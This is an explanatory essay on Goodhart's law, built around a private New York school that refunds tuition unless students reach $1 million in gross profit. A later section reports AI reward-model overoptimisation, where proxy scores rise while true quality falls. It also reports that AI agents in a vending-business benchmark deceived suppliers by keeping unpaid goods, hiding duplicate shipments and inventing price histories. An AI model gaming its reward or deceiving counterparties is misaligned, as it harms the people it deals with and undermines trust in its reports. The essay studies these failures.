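# Profit as a Measure of Schooling: Goodhart's Law and Short Time Horizons

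## The million-dollar guarantee and the terms needed to discuss it

Founders School is a private high school in New York City for teenagers who want to start companies. It is part of Alpha School, a network of private schools that teach academic subjects through software. Tuition is $150,000 a year, or $600,000 for the full four years. In 2026 the school promised to refund a family's tuition if the student did not generate $1 million in gross profit by graduation, at about 18. Gross profit is sales minus the direct cost of the goods sold.

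Schools and governments have long judged education by what students earn soon afterwards. Founders School goes further than most by naming a sum, a date and a penalty. That makes it a useful case for examining Goodhart's law: a number that tracks something valuable tends to stop tracking it once people have a stake in raising the number.

### The school and its promise

MacKenzie Price founded Alpha in Austin, Texas, in 2014. Joe Liemandt, a software billionaire, joined later as a second co-founder and is now its principal. *Wealthy parents pay $75,000 for Alpha’s two-hour AI school day* (Arshad, 2026), citing *The New York Times*, reports that the network had about 1,500 students on roughly 50 campuses by autumn 2026. Alpha has no teachers in the usual sense. An app called TimeBack sets the work, and adults called guides coach and motivate the students.

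Most of the detail on Founders School comes from Nat Eliason, the writer and entrepreneur who runs it day to day. Jorgenson (2026) interviewed him in May for *The Elite Private High School Where Students Earn A Million Dollars*, and The OSVerse's *The High School That Guarantees You'll Make $1 Million (Ep. 325)* followed after he moved to New York in June. By his account, students at Alpha's Austin high school asked for a more serious entrepreneurship programme, and Liemandt responded with a whole school and the guarantee. Liemandt hired Cameron Sorsby, who had run an alternative to college called Praxis for ten years, and Sorsby recruited Eliason. Eliason recalls first thinking the guarantee was "the worst business idea I've ever heard". He changed his mind after working with Alpha's students and thinking about what AI tools now let a teenager build.

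The planned day has three hours of academics in the morning, with an AI tutor and no homework, and then business work from noon to 5. Students spend about 70% of their business time on their own ventures and the rest on workshops in skills such as sales and copywriting, visits from founders, and book discussions. The afternoons add up to roughly 1,000 hours a year. The plan for what students do first seems to have still been changing. In May, Eliason told Jorgenson that students would spend the first two months selling, beginning with water bottles and candy on a New York pier. In the later interview, he wanted them to show real knowledge of some subject before they worked on a business.

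The short morning frees the afternoon, so much depends on it, and the evidence about it is mixed. Eliason told Jorgenson that in the latest round of a standardised test Alpha's students were all in the top 1 or 2%, in every subject and every grade. Arshad reports internal data in which only 42% of students met the network's own goal of learning twice as fast in both math and reading. About a fifth of the students at Alpha's private campuses scored at or below the national median in math. These figures are consistent if Eliason meant each grade's average, since a grade can have a very high average and still include struggling children. But parents would form very different impressions of the school depending on which figure they heard.

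Eliason told Jorgenson in May that the first class would start in September 2026 with about 20 students. Maddock (2026), in *The New York private school where students graduate as millionaires*, gave the same figure in late June. In the OSVerse interview, Eliason put the maximum at 20 and expected 10 to 12. These forecasts all predate the start of term, so they don't show whether the class met in September or how many students came. A four-year class that started then would graduate in 2030, so the guarantee has no results yet. The longer-term ambition is to have 1,000 students in New York, and ten campuses of that size within ten years.

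Accounts of what the school promised also differ. The CSR Journal's *$1 Million Salary or Full Refund* describes it as a salary. The same article gives tuition as $40,000, the price of Alpha's Austin high school, which would make sense if it describes the scheme when Eliason and Sorsby still planned a programme inside that school. Maddock describes a business worth $1 million, under a headline about millionaires. Jorgenson spoke of a "million-dollar business" and, a little later, of a quarter of a million dollars a year on the bottom line, which normally means net profit. Eliason also said "million-dollar company" in that conversation. He was precise only in the later one, when he corrected the host's "revenue" to gross profit, the measure the school chose after rejecting valuation, revenue and net profit. The school also subtracts advertising, which accountants usually don't deduct when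 calculating gross profit.

The differences are large. A student might sell $1.6 million of phone accessories over four years, pay $400,000 for the stock and spend $200,000 on advertising. By the school's measure that comes to $1 million, so the school keeps the tuition. If the student also paid $700,000 to freelancers, only $300,000 would remain before tax, so the student would not be a millionaire and would never have drawn a salary close to $1 million. Whether a buyer would pay $1 million for the firm depends on whether the sales will continue, and a four-year total is a poor guide to that.

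### Goal, proxy, target and horizon

A *goal* here is something people want schooling to achieve, and they usually want several things. In *On Education* (2006), the philosopher Harry Brighouse argues for four goals: children should learn to govern their own lives, take part in the economy, flourish, and act as citizens. Making money falls mostly under taking part in the economy.

Eliason's own list is nearly as broad. He told Jorgenson that he wants students to earn excellent scores on the SAT (the main American college entrance test), write an essay every week without AI, read a great deal, and understand why building a business can be good for other people. If they came out "completely money obsessed", he said, the school would have failed. In the OSVerse interview, he said his personal test is whether graduates could teach a class at Harvard Business School. So it would be unfair to say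 that Founders School treats $1 million as the purpose of education. But financial accounts don't show judgement or character, and most of the things on his list are hard to measure at all.

People therefore use a *proxy*, a measurable stand-in for the goal. An SAT score is a proxy for academic skill. Gross profit is a proxy for entrepreneurial ability, and it seems reasonable at first because strangers rarely hand over money for nothing. Measuring a proxy does no harm in itself. A school could record every student's profit alongside essays and test scores without acting on it.

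A measure becomes a *target* when someone attaches a reward or a penalty to it. The guarantee does this to profit but to nothing else on Eliason's list, so the school owes no refund if a student writes badly at 18. Eliason describes the guarantee as a "forcing function" that puts pressure on the staff to work out how to teach entrepreneurship. A couple of parents have asked to opt out of it because they feared that the pressure would reach their child. Eliason, who is designing the curriculum, already felt some of that pressure himself months before the first class was due to start. He told Jorgenson that, given the promise, it was scary to take time away from the business work for reading and writing, even though he thinks they are just as important.

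The *horizon* is the date at which someone measures success; later results do not count. Here it is graduation. One student might graduate with $950,000 in gross profit and a firm that is growing every month, while another made $1,050,000 from a fad that died two years earlier. Under the guarantee, the second student is a success and the first is owed a refund. Few people who cared about the students' futures would rank them that way. Moving the horizon to age 25, for example, could easily reverse the order without any change in what either student had learned.

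### Where Goodhart's law comes from

The law began as an aside about money. In 1975 Charles Goodhart, an economist who advised the Bank of England, gave a paper on British monetary policy at a conference in Australia. Economists had been fitting equations to British data of roughly this form:

log M = a + b · log Y − c · r

M is the stock of money, Y is national income and r is an interest rate. The coefficients a, b and c had looked fairly steady during the 1960s. If they stay constant, a central bank can solve for the r that will produce the M it wants. In 1971 the Bank dropped its ceilings on bank lending and relied more on interest rates, and the equations promptly failed. Broad money grew by about a quarter a year in 1972 and 1973, far faster than they predicted. Banks had begun to compete for large deposits, and at times a company could borrow from one bank and deposit the money at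 a higher rate with another, which increased M without anyone buying or making anything more. The coefficients had reflected how banks and firms behaved under the old rules, and the new rules changed that behavior.

Goodhart remarked, half in jest, that any observed statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon ...".

Donald Campbell, an American psychologist who studied how to evaluate social programmes, reached a related conclusion independently. In *Assessing the Impact of Planned Social Change* (1976) he wrote that the more people use a quantitative indicator to make social decisions, the more it will be subject to "corruption pressures", and the more it will "distort and corrupt the social processes it is intended to monitor". One of his examples was the share of crimes that a police force solves. Detectives could raise it by offering lenient treatment to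 a burglar who confessed to many other burglaries. The figure then overstated how much the police had solved, and the people who admitted to the most crimes got the best deals. By the same reasoning, he thought that achievement tests could be good indicators while teachers aimed at general competence, but that they lost their value when the scores became the purpose of the teaching.

The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern wrote the sentence that most people quote as Goodhart's law, in a 1997 article on the auditing of British universities: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." Keith Hoskin, a scholar of accounting, had written in a 1996 essay on accountability that every measure which becomes a target becomes a bad measure, and he credited the idea to Goodhart. Strathern's example, taken from Hoskin, was the upper-second-class degree. The more everyone expects students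 to get one, the less an examiner can learn from it about any particular student. Alpha ran into a similar problem when it surveyed its students on whether they loved school. Eliason told The OSVerse that it stopped asking when 90% or more kept answering yes, because the staff no longer learned much from the answer. It now asks whether they like school more than vacation, and 54% say they do.

These are three different claims, though people often confuse them. Goodhart was talking about a statistical relationship that a policymaker tries to use for control, which can break down even if nobody cheats. Suppose that among teenagers who started businesses on their own initiative, those with the most profit also understood customers and costs the best. No school stood to lose $600,000 over those teenagers. Once a school has that much at stake, its staff will look for every way to raise profit,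 including ways that teach the student very little, and the pattern may weaken even if every sale is real and the accounts are honest.

Campbell's claim is broader and, for a school, more worrying. He expected that the more heavily a measure was used, the more it would damage both the figures and the activity behind them. Here, the figures would be distorted if, for example, family friends bought a student's product as a favour, and the activity behind them is the teaching.

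Strathern's version is the easiest to remember but the least careful. It doesn't allow for degrees or give a mechanism, and read literally it is false, or at least much too strong. The driving test is a target for everyone who takes it, and learners practise the exact manoeuvres that examiners ask for, yet people who pass can generally drive. Whether a target ruins a measure must depend on how closely the measure follows the goal and on what people can do to raise the measure without advancing the goal. So it seems better to keep Goodhart's word "tend", which Strathern dropped, and to take *Goodhart's law* as the claim that a proxy tends to lose its link to the goal once someone makes it a target.

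### The question for Founders School

Suppose, then, that a student reaches $1 million in gross profit by 18. What has been shown about the student's education?

If a Founders School graduate becomes a millionaire, that is surely some evidence about the school, but Eliason's own examples suggest it is hard to interpret. To show that the target is within reach, he points to Zach Yadegari, who at 19 had already sold an app called Cal AI, for $50 million by Eliason's account, after going to what Eliason calls a normal school. If a teenager can do that without Founders School, a millionaire graduate is weak evidence that the school made the difference.

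In the other, much smaller example, Eliason introduced a student at Alpha's Austin high school to someone who wanted help with OpenClaw, a program for running AI agents. The student earned $250 for a two-hour call, charged $1,000 the next time on Eliason's advice, and made more than $10,000 over the spring through referrals. The student clearly knew something that people would pay for, and probably learned a fair amount about pricing. But the money also depended on Eliason's contacts, and on a few months when many adults wanted to learn a new tool and few people could teach it. The $10,000 total doesn't show how much came from skills the student will still have at 30 rather than from the circumstances of that spring.

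## Four ways a measure and its goal come apart

Luck is only one reason a student's profit can mislead. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four types of failure: regressional, extremal, causal and adversarial. The types often occur together, but detecting each one at Founders School would take different evidence.

In their setup, every possible situation has a value on the goal, G, and a value on the proxy, M. The person in charge can observe only M, and accepts only situations in which M is at least some threshold c. At Founders School, M is a student's gross profit and c is $1 million. Let G be the student's skill at running a business. This leaves out most of what Eliason wants from the school, but it is the part that profit is most likely to measure well. *Optimisation pressure* is how hard people or machines push to raise M, and raising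 c is one way to increase that pressure.

### Regressional: skill and luck

In the simplest model, the measure M is the goal G plus noise (M = G + noise). The pupil with the highest mark in an exam usually knows the subject well, but also had a good day and got questions that suited them. Selecting the pupil with the highest mark therefore selects partly for luck, so that pupil's next mark will probably be lower, even if they know just as much.

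For student profit, suppose that

profit score = skill + luck

where skill and luck are independent and both follow bell curves centred on zero. Let skill have a variance of 1 and luck a variance of 3. (Variance is the square of the standard deviation, the usual measure of spread, and these values are invented.) Independent variances add, so the profit score has a variance of 4 and a standard deviation of 2.

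Now take a student whose profit is two standard deviations above the mean, which is a score of 4. With bell curves, the expected skill is the score multiplied by skill's share of the total variance:

E[skill | profit = 4] = 4 × 1 / (1 + 3) = 1

Skill has a standard deviation of 1, so on average this student should be one standard deviation above the mean in skill, with the other 3 points of profit due to luck. Only about one student in 44 makes at least this much profit, but about one in six has at least that much skill. Roughly one in eight students with exactly this profit would have below-average skill.

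Even so, higher profit always goes with higher expected skill in this model. A school that wanted the most skilful students and knew only their profits should still choose the most profitable, but it should expect their skill to be less exceptional than their profits.

*Some Comments on “Goodhart Taxonomy”* objects that this may just be the error to expect from an imperfect measure, and so irrelevant to Goodhart's law. That seems partly right, since nobody in the example changes their behaviour. But the gap between score and skill grows as the threshold rises, and is easy to forget when we see only the winners.

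The school could check for this by having students start a second, unrelated business. Their skill would carry over but their luck would not, so students who scored 4 the first time should average 1 the second time, only half a standard deviation above the mean profit. If they did nearly as well again, luck would matter much less than the example assumes. The school would have to keep money and customers from the first business out of the second, or the result would overstate skill.

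### Extremal: the pattern changes at the top

When nobody sets a length, longer school essays tend to be better, because pupils with more to say write more. That may hold for essays of 300 to 1,500 words, but we can't use it to judge one of 20,000.

Manheim and Garrabrant describe two ways this can happen. People may have learned a simplified relationship that roughly fits the cases they have seen but becomes less accurate beyond them. Or the underlying process may change when the measure M passes some value a, so that the goal G equals M + x up to a and M + y above it. One of their examples is an instrument that reads too low in winds stronger than it was built for. Its readings may track wind damage well in weaker winds.

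A teenager who goes from $500 to $5,000 selling candy on a pier has probably learned something about customers and costs. Making $1 million in four years means averaging $250,000 a year, which usually takes a different kind of business. The student may need heavy advertising, hired help or a product that spreads online, and much of the skill may belong to other people. So the link between profit and learning in small ventures could not hold near $1 million, where the guarantee applies.

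The school could test this by having experienced founders grade written records of the students' decisions without seeing the profits. It would then compare the grades of students who made about $10,000, $100,000 and $1 million. If grades rose between $10,000 and $100,000 but flattened or fell by $1 million, that would suggest an extremal failure. But with at most 20 students in the first class, the school would need years to collect enough cases near $1 million.

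### Causal: raising the measure directly

Students who sit near the front of a class typically get better grades. *Building Less Flawed Metrics* (Manheim, 2018) gives the example of a teacher who responds by seating the weakest students in front. The relationship between seating and grades will then probably disappear. Presumably, keen students had been choosing the front seats, and moving a student forward doesn't make them keener.

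A third factor X causes both the measure M and the goal G, so the two correlate. Raising M in a way that bypasses both X and G leaves the goal unchanged. The crudest example is a teacher who alters the grades. Manheim and Garrabrant give a subtler one, in which scores on two tests correlate partly because both reward general test-taking skill. If a teacher trains that skill, the remaining differences in scores come from other things, and each test predicts the other less well. The students aren't necessarily worse off, but trying to raise scores further may achieve less or even do harm.

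With student profit, the third factor might be initiative. Teenagers who look for customers themselves make more money and also learn more about what customers want. If a guide finds a student a wealthy client, profit rises but initiative doesn't. Eliason's introduction for the OpenClaw student may have been partly a case of this.

A school could test whether profit reflects skill by introducing a randomly chosen half of its students to a customer who is ready to buy, then later giving all the students the same pricing and selling tasks. If the students with introductions earned more but did no better on the tasks, their extra profit would not reflect extra skill.

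### Adversarial: other people have their own aims

Students, parents and staff also react to what the school measures. Manheim imagines the same teacher announcing that part of the grade will depend on seat position instead of quizzes. Students then have a reason to compete for the front row, and the grades become a worse guide to learning.

Manheim and Garrabrant represent an incentive by adding the measure, M, to the other person's existing goal. That person then looks for a cause of M that whoever set the measure had ignored. Manheim and Garrabrant call this a cobra effect, after a story, possibly a legend, that British officials in colonial India paid a reward for dead cobras and people bred cobras to kill. Outsiders can also exploit a measure without such a reward if they know how someone will use it and can tie their own aims to it.

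To avoid a refund under the guarantee, staff could steer students towards businesses whose main expenses, such as freelancers' pay, fall outside the school's definition of profit. They could also ask friends of the school to buy from the students. Or, without any dishonesty, they could move hours from essays to sales.

Families have the opposite incentive near the threshold. A family loses its refund if the student finishes even slightly above $1 million. Unless the contract prevents it, the family would gain by delaying the last few invoices until after graduation.

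With enough graduates, an auditor could look for signs of both. If nobody were manipulating the totals, about as many students should finish slightly above $1 million as slightly below it. An excess just above that amount would suggest staff had found extra sales, and an excess just below would suggest families had postponed some. The auditor could also check how much revenue came from relatives and friends of the school.

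### When luck is heavy-tailed

The skill-and-luck calculation used bell curves, in which extreme luck is very rare. It is less rare in business, where a few young founders sell an app for tens of millions of dollars while most make very little. A distribution is *heavy-tailed* if the probability of extreme values falls more slowly than any exponential curve. The best-known kind is the power law, in which values twice as large might be four times as rare, however large the values are. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, note that other researchers have found power laws throughout economics. How heavy the tail is for teenagers' businesses is unknown.

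An example shows why the tail matters. Suppose half of all students are skilled, skill adds exactly $100,000 to a student's profit, and the rest of the profit is luck. The table gives the percentage of skilled students among those whose profit exceeds each threshold, for three kinds of luck: a bell curve with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of $100,000, an exponential distribution with a mean of $100,000, and the power law just described, starting at $50,000.

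| Profit bar | Bell curve | Exponential | Power law |
|---|---|---|---|
| $200,000 | 87% | 73% | 80% |
| $500,000 | 99% | 73% | 61% |
| $1 million | over 99.9% | 73% | 55% |
| $10 million | over 99.9% | 73% | just over 50% |

To clear a $1 million bar, a skilled student needs $900,000 of luck and an unskilled one needs the full $1 million. Under the power law, getting at least $900,000 is only (1,000/900)² ≈ 1.23 times as likely as getting at least $1 million, so about 55% of those who clear the bar are skilled. At $10 million, the skilled student needs $9.9 million of luck and the unskilled one needs $10 million, so skill barely helps. At $50,000, everyone clears the bar, so only 50% of those who clear it are skilled. The best bar is $150,000, where the skilled share is 90%. As the bar rises above that, the share falls toward 50%.

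The opposite happens when luck follows a bell curve. Each additional $100,000 of luck is so much rarer than the last that the students who need less of it soon make up nearly all the winners.

El-Mhamdi and Hoang proved general results of this kind for M = G + error, where M is the measure and G is the goal. When the goal has an upper limit and the error is exponential, the expected goal rises with selection pressure and then levels off. They call this *weak* Goodhart, since further pressure is useless. When the error follows a power law, the expected goal rises and then falls back to what it would have been without selection. This is *strong* Goodhart, since more pressure does harm over part of the range.

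They also offer a rule of thumb for heavy-tailed errors, which is that selecting a smaller fraction than √(1/ρ² − 1) can be counterproductive, where ρ is the overall correlation between the measure and the goal. With a correlation of 0.9, the limit is about the top half. With 0.99 it is about the top 14%, and choosing the top 1% safely would require a correlation of 0.99995. Few measures of people come anywhere near 0.99. The rule is meant for small errors, so it doesn't directly apply to the skill-and-luck example, where the correlation is 0.5.

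Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, reached a similar result for AI systems that learn from an imperfect measure of what people want. If the error is independent of the goal and its tail is heavy enough, and clearly heavier than the goal's, the expected goal among the winners returns to the overall average as the bar rises. The word "catastrophic" overstates this result, since the expected goal falls no lower than average. They also proved that if the error is independent and its tail is light enough, the expected goal keeps rising without limit, provided the goal has no upper limit.

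Selecting on a measure can give worse-than-average results only if the error is related to the goal. El-Mhamdi and Hoang construct a case in which the errors average zero and have the same variance at every level of the goal, yet the expected value of the goal falls without limit as the bar for selection rises. This happens because the errors have their heaviest tail where the goal is worst. At a school, the students with the poorest judgement might bet everything on long shots. Most of them would lose, but a few would win enormous sums, and a high enough bar for profit would select mainly those few.

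Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, dropped the assumption of independence more generally. For bell curves, the multiplier that turns a profit score into expected skill becomes

(a + c) / (a + b + 2c)

where a is the variance of skill, b is the variance of luck, and c is their covariance, which is positive if skilled students also tend to be lucky. With a = 1, b = 3 and c = 0 this gives ¼, as before. But suppose weaker students get far more help from their parents and guides, so that c = −1.2. The multiplier is then −⅛, and higher profit predicts *lower* skill without any heavy tails. Majka and El-Mhamdi show that, with bell curves, the goal keeps rising as long as it varies more than the error does.

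A proxy can therefore stay useful under heavy pressure. It helps if the errors have light tails and are unrelated to the goal. It also helps if the goal has the heavier tail, because El-Mhamdi and Hoang find that the measure then becomes an excellent guide at the very top. If a few teenagers are vastly better at business than everyone else, extreme profits might identify them well. Some errors do no harm. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) gives the example of a measure that is too high by the same amount for everyone, which doesn't change the ranking.

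The table also depends on skill adding to luck. Skill may well multiply it, because a capable founder gets more out of the same opportunity. If skill doubled what a student would earn from luck alone, then under the same power law skilled students would make up 80% of the winners at every bar from $100,000 up. So heavy-tailed luck doesn't by itself show that $1 million is a bad test, though it does mean that a higher bar isn't automatically better.

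### How the gap grows with pressure

A school can't put the same students through four years again under more pressure, but AI researchers can do something similar with language models. Developers often train these models with a *reward model*, a program trained on human comparisons to predict which of two answers people would prefer. Its score is a proxy for what people want.

The classic experiment is by Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Human judgements are expensive, so they replaced people with a reward model of 6 billion parameters, which they called the gold model. They used its labels on 100,000 pairs of answers to train smaller proxy models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters. They then optimized a language model's answers for higher proxy scores and measured how the gold scores changed. They used two methods. In best-of-n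 sampling, the language model writes n answers and the researchers keep the one with the highest proxy score. In reinforcement learning, training changes the language model itself.

They measured pressure by d, the square root of a quantity called KL divergence, which reflects how far the answers have moved from those the model gave originally. These curves fitted the gold score R:

best-of-n: R = d(α − βd)

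reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β log d)

Here α sets how fast the gold score rises at first, and β sets how quickly the gains wear off. The best-of-n curve is an upside-down parabola that peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to zero at d = α/β, while the proxy score keeps climbing. Gao and colleagues chose this formula using values of n up to 1,000, and it then predicted the results for n up to 60,000. Larger proxy models had a smaller β, and more data also helped. Proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons did little better than chance.

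Noise that follows a bell curve can't explain the fall, because in the skill-and-luck model higher profit always means higher expected skill. Gao and colleagues attribute the fall mainly to extremal failure, in which the optimised answers became unlike those the proxy was trained on. They didn't expect adversarial failure, because they thought their models were too weak to manipulate the proxy deliberately.

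They also had no clean formula for the effect of more data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, supplied one. In their theory, the best achievable gain grows roughly as

√min(log N, K)

where N is the number of comparisons behind the proxy and K is the KL divergence. Once K passes about log N, extra pressure gains nothing and risks doing harm. They tested the part about data with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons, and the formula fitted closely. Data helps very slowly on this account. Going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises √log N by only about 40%.

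If something similar holds for schools, how hard a school should push on a measure depends on how much it knows about what it wants. In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) prove a related result that they call Goldilocks' law. In their model, optimising an imperfect proxy can improve on the status quo if the optimiser's abilities are limited enough, but a sufficiently capable optimiser using the same proxy causes disaster.

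Other experiments show that the problem also occurs with rewards that aren't learned from comparisons. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) used rubrics, lists of criteria like a teacher's marking scheme. On medical questions unlike those in training, the gold score peaked at 31.2% around training step 240 and was lower by step 600, while the proxy score kept rising to 72%.

*Better Call Reward* (2026) reports that a legal-reasoning model's accuracy on held-out questions fell from 50% to 33% between training steps 15 and 45 of 476, while its proxy reward rose. After training, its answers were longer and had more citations and legal jargon. On a 320-question test, it got 141 questions wrong that it had answered correctly before training, and only 4 right that it had previously got wrong.

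So nobody can assume that optimizing a measure is safe at first. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* lists other possible patterns, including steady improvement and a decline followed by recovery. These experiments can't show where on such a curve $1 million of student profit would fall.

AI agents instructed only to make money provide closer evidence. Andon Labs, which tests AI models, introduced a simulated vending-machine business in *Vending-Bench* (2025) to see whether models could stay coherent over long tasks. In the current version, a model starts with $500 and has one simulated year to make as much as it can. Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) gives average final balances of $14,428 for GPT-6 Sol, $10,537 for Grok 4.7 and $9,235 for Claude Opus 5.5, compared with a record of $15,515 for GPT-6 Astra. The balances don't reveal that the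 three newer models all deceived their suppliers. GPT-6 Sol kept goods it hadn't paid for, Grok 4.7 hid duplicate shipments as a written policy, and Opus 5.5 invented price histories and misled suppliers about terms they had already agreed. In December, Andon Labs moved on to real businesses with *Make Me a Million-Bench*, which ranks models by profit. Faisal (2026), in *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours*, reports that three models started five businesses each, with $1,000 per business, and that all 15 lost money. GPT-6.2 Astra ranked first with an average loss of $89 and no sales, so a model that did nothing would have ranked higher.

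## How a rewarded measure changes what is taught

The AI models in those business tests only had to make money, but teachers have several tasks, most of which nobody has a good way to score. If a school rewards one of these tasks, its teachers have a reason to spend less time on the rest, even when nobody falsifies the figures and luck doesn't affect them.

### Paying for one task out of several

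The economists Holmstrom and Milgrom built the standard model of this problem in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (1991). They began by asking why many employees earned a fixed wage, even in jobs where the employer had good figures for some of the work. Economic theory at the time implied that employers should usually reward measured output, because people work harder for a reward. The main drawback, according to this theory, was that a bonus based on an unreliable measure makes a worker's income unpredictable.

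One of their examples was an American dispute over whether to pay teachers according to their students' test scores. Supporters expected teachers to work harder. Critics expected them to neglect curiosity, creative thinking and communication, and to drill the basic skills on the tests. One ninth-grade teacher in South Carolina had already given her geography students answers to the state tests.

In a simple version of the model, a teacher divides effort between basic skills, t₁, and higher-order thinking, t₂. The result is worth B(t₁, t₂) to the school, and the effort costs the teacher C(t₁, t₂). Only basic skills produce a test score:

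x = t₁ + noise

The teacher's pay is αx + β, where β is a fixed wage and α is the bonus per point. If the noise has variance σ² and r is how much the teacher dislikes risk, the school and the teacher together gain

B(t₁, t₂) − C(t₁, t₂) − ½rα²σ²

The school picks the α that makes this as large as possible, knowing that the teacher will then choose whatever effort suits the teacher best. If basic skills were the only task, the best bonus would be

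α = B₁ / (1 + rσ²C₁₁)

B₁ is the value of a little more effort on basic skills, and C₁₁ is how quickly that effort gets harder as the teacher does more of it. This bonus is above zero whenever the extra teaching is worth anything. Adding the unmeasured task changes it to

α = (B₁ − B₂C₁₂/C₂₂) / (1 + rσ²(C₁₁ − C₁₂²/C₂₂))

B₂ and C₂₂ are the same quantities for higher-order thinking, and C₁₂ is how much harder one task gets when the teacher does more of the other. If both tasks draw on the same hours and energy, C₁₂ is positive, and each extra unit of effort on basic skills displaces C₁₂/C₂₂ units of effort on higher-order thinking. The school has to subtract the value of that lost teaching when it sets the bonus. If the two tasks are equally valuable and an extra hour on basic skills takes 48 minutes from higher-order thinking, the subtraction removes four-fifths of the value that justified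 the bonus. If the displaced teaching were worth more than the extra hour on basic skills, the best bonus would be negative.

A more accurate test doesn't solve this. Perfect accuracy would make σ² zero and remove the cost of risk, but the school would still have to subtract the lost teaching when setting the bonus. However, C₁₂ can be negative. A teacher who has taught fractions well may find it easier to teach children to reason with them, and then the best bonus is larger than it would be for basic skills alone.

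Holmstrom and Milgrom give the example of home renovation, where a homeowner can easily check whether a builder finishes on time but can't easily measure courtesy or attention to detail. Suppose the builder finds both kinds of work equally tiring and is happy to work a certain number of hours without a bonus, and that the job is worthless without some care. With any bonus for speed, the builder puts every hour into speed, which makes the job worthless. With a fixed fee, the builder works the hours they don't mind and divides them as the homeowner asks. So the best bonus is zero, even for a builder who doesn't mind risk. Holmstrom and Milgrom think this is why bonuses for finishing on time are rare in home renovation but common in commercial construction, where buyers can specify and check quality.

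The model depends heavily on the assumption that people will do some decent unmeasured work without a bonus. If a teacher wouldn't, paying a fixed wage would be a poor choice. The model also fits best when pay covers a short period, such as a month or a year, and rises steadily with the score. The guarantee covers four years and depends on a single threshold, so these formulas don't apply directly to Founders School, though the competition for hours still does.

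A strong incentive is also safer when the person receiving it owns the lasting results of their work. In fast-food chains, managers of company-owned restaurants typically got no bonus for sales or profit, while franchisees paid royalties of at most 10% of sales and kept the rest. A franchisee who neglects the restaurant owns a worse restaurant as a result, so the chain can more safely give them a large stake in each sale. At Founders School, the students, rather than the staff, will own whatever the students know at 18. Giving staff a strong stake in profit, as the guarantee does, is therefore probably more dangerous than giving one to students. This assumes that a 15-year-old thinks enough about what they will want to know at 30.

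Eliason reasoned similarly when the school chose its measure. He told The OSVerse that a net profit target would have given staff a reason to tell students not to hire anyone or order another production run. Because the school uses gross profit, students can build a team without lowering the total. But advertising is still subtracted, so staff still have a reason to discourage any campaign that would pay off only after graduation.

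### Five hours in an afternoon

Suppose a Founders School student spends *a* of the afternoon's five business hours selling now and *b* hours on study that pays off only after graduation. Let

goal = √a + √b

measure = √a

The square roots reflect diminishing returns, since the first hour of anything usually achieves more than the fifth. The goal is highest, at 3.16, when study and selling get 2.5 hours each, and the measure is then 1.58. The measure is highest with five hours of selling and no study. It rises 41%, to 2.24, so the afternoons look much better to anyone who sees only the sales, but the goal falls 29%, also to 2.24.

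That case is extreme, because nobody at the school ignores the goal entirely. Suppose instead that the staff try to maximise the goal plus k times the measure, where k is the extra weight the reward gives to selling. The ratio of selling to study is then (1 + k)².

| Extra weight on the measure (k) | Hours selling | Hours studying | Change in measure | Change in goal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.5 | 2.5 | 0 | 0 |
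| 0.5 | 3.5 | 1.5 | +18% | −2% |
| 1 | 4 | 1 | +26% | −5% |
| 2 | 4.5 | 0.5 | +34% | −11% |
| Measure only | 5 | 0 | +41% | −29% |

A mild reward does little harm here, because moving a few minutes away from the best split makes almost no difference. Losing the last remaining half hour of study does more harm than losing the two hours cut before it.

The example also keeps the total at five hours, but one purpose of a reward is to get people to do more. If four-fifths of the time goes to selling, about 33 extra minutes a day would restore the goal to its original level. If no time goes to study, restoring it would take ten hours of selling a day. So a moderate reward could easily do good on balance, especially in a school where people had been doing very little.

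### When teachers can win prizes

In primary schools in western Kenya in the 1990s, teachers were absent about 20% of the time, and many of those who came to work were in the staff room when they should have been in class. Glewwe, Ilias and Kremer (2010) analysed a randomised trial in which, for two years, a Dutch charity offered prizes to the teachers in 50 of 100 such schools. The prizes, which included suits, tea sets and bed linen, were worth between 21% and 43% of a month's salary and depended on the whole school's average in the district exams for grades 4 to 8.

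The charity had anticipated some obvious tricks. It counted only pupils enrolled at the start, so schools couldn't gain by recruiting strong ones. It also gave very low marks to pupils who missed the exam, so schools couldn't gain by keeping weak ones at home.

By the second year, the schools that could win prizes were 0.22 standard deviations ahead on the prize formula, enough to move a typical pupil from the 50th percentile to about the 59th. But roughly two-thirds of that gain came from persuading more pupils to take the exam. In most subjects a pupil who missed the exam got 15 marks out of 100, while one who guessed at random could expect about 25, so a school could raise its average without teaching its pupils anything more. The dropout rate, which the charity had hoped to reduce, didn't change.

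In the programme's schools, pupils who took the district exams scored about 0.14 standard deviations higher than pupils in comparison schools. The difference was close to zero on a separate exam run by the charity, which did not count towards the prizes and consisted mostly of fill-in-the-blank questions. Headmasters reported more exam-preparation sessions, but teachers did not come to school more often. Three-quarters of the teachers surveyed said they had set more homework because of the programme, but pupils reported no increase. A year after the prizes ended, the programme's schools no longer scored higher on the formula used to award them.

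This looks like a narrow response to a narrow reward, but it isn't the loss in the worked example. Glewwe and colleagues would have expected broader learning to fall if the preparation had displaced better teaching, but they found no fall. Perhaps the extra sessions mostly used time when the teachers would otherwise not have taught. The estimates are also too imprecise to rule out moderate gains in broader learning, and even the gap between the two exams isn't statistically significant.

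Some American evidence in their review is less reassuring. Daniel Koretz estimated that a Kentucky programme raised scores by 0.5 to 0.6 standard deviations on the test that determined teachers' rewards, but by much less on another. Brian Jacob and Steven Levitt estimated that 4 to 5% of Chicago's elementary school teachers helped their pupils cheat, and that cheating increased once the stakes rose. David Figlio and Joshua Winicki found that school districts in Virginia put more calories into lunches on days with high-stakes tests.

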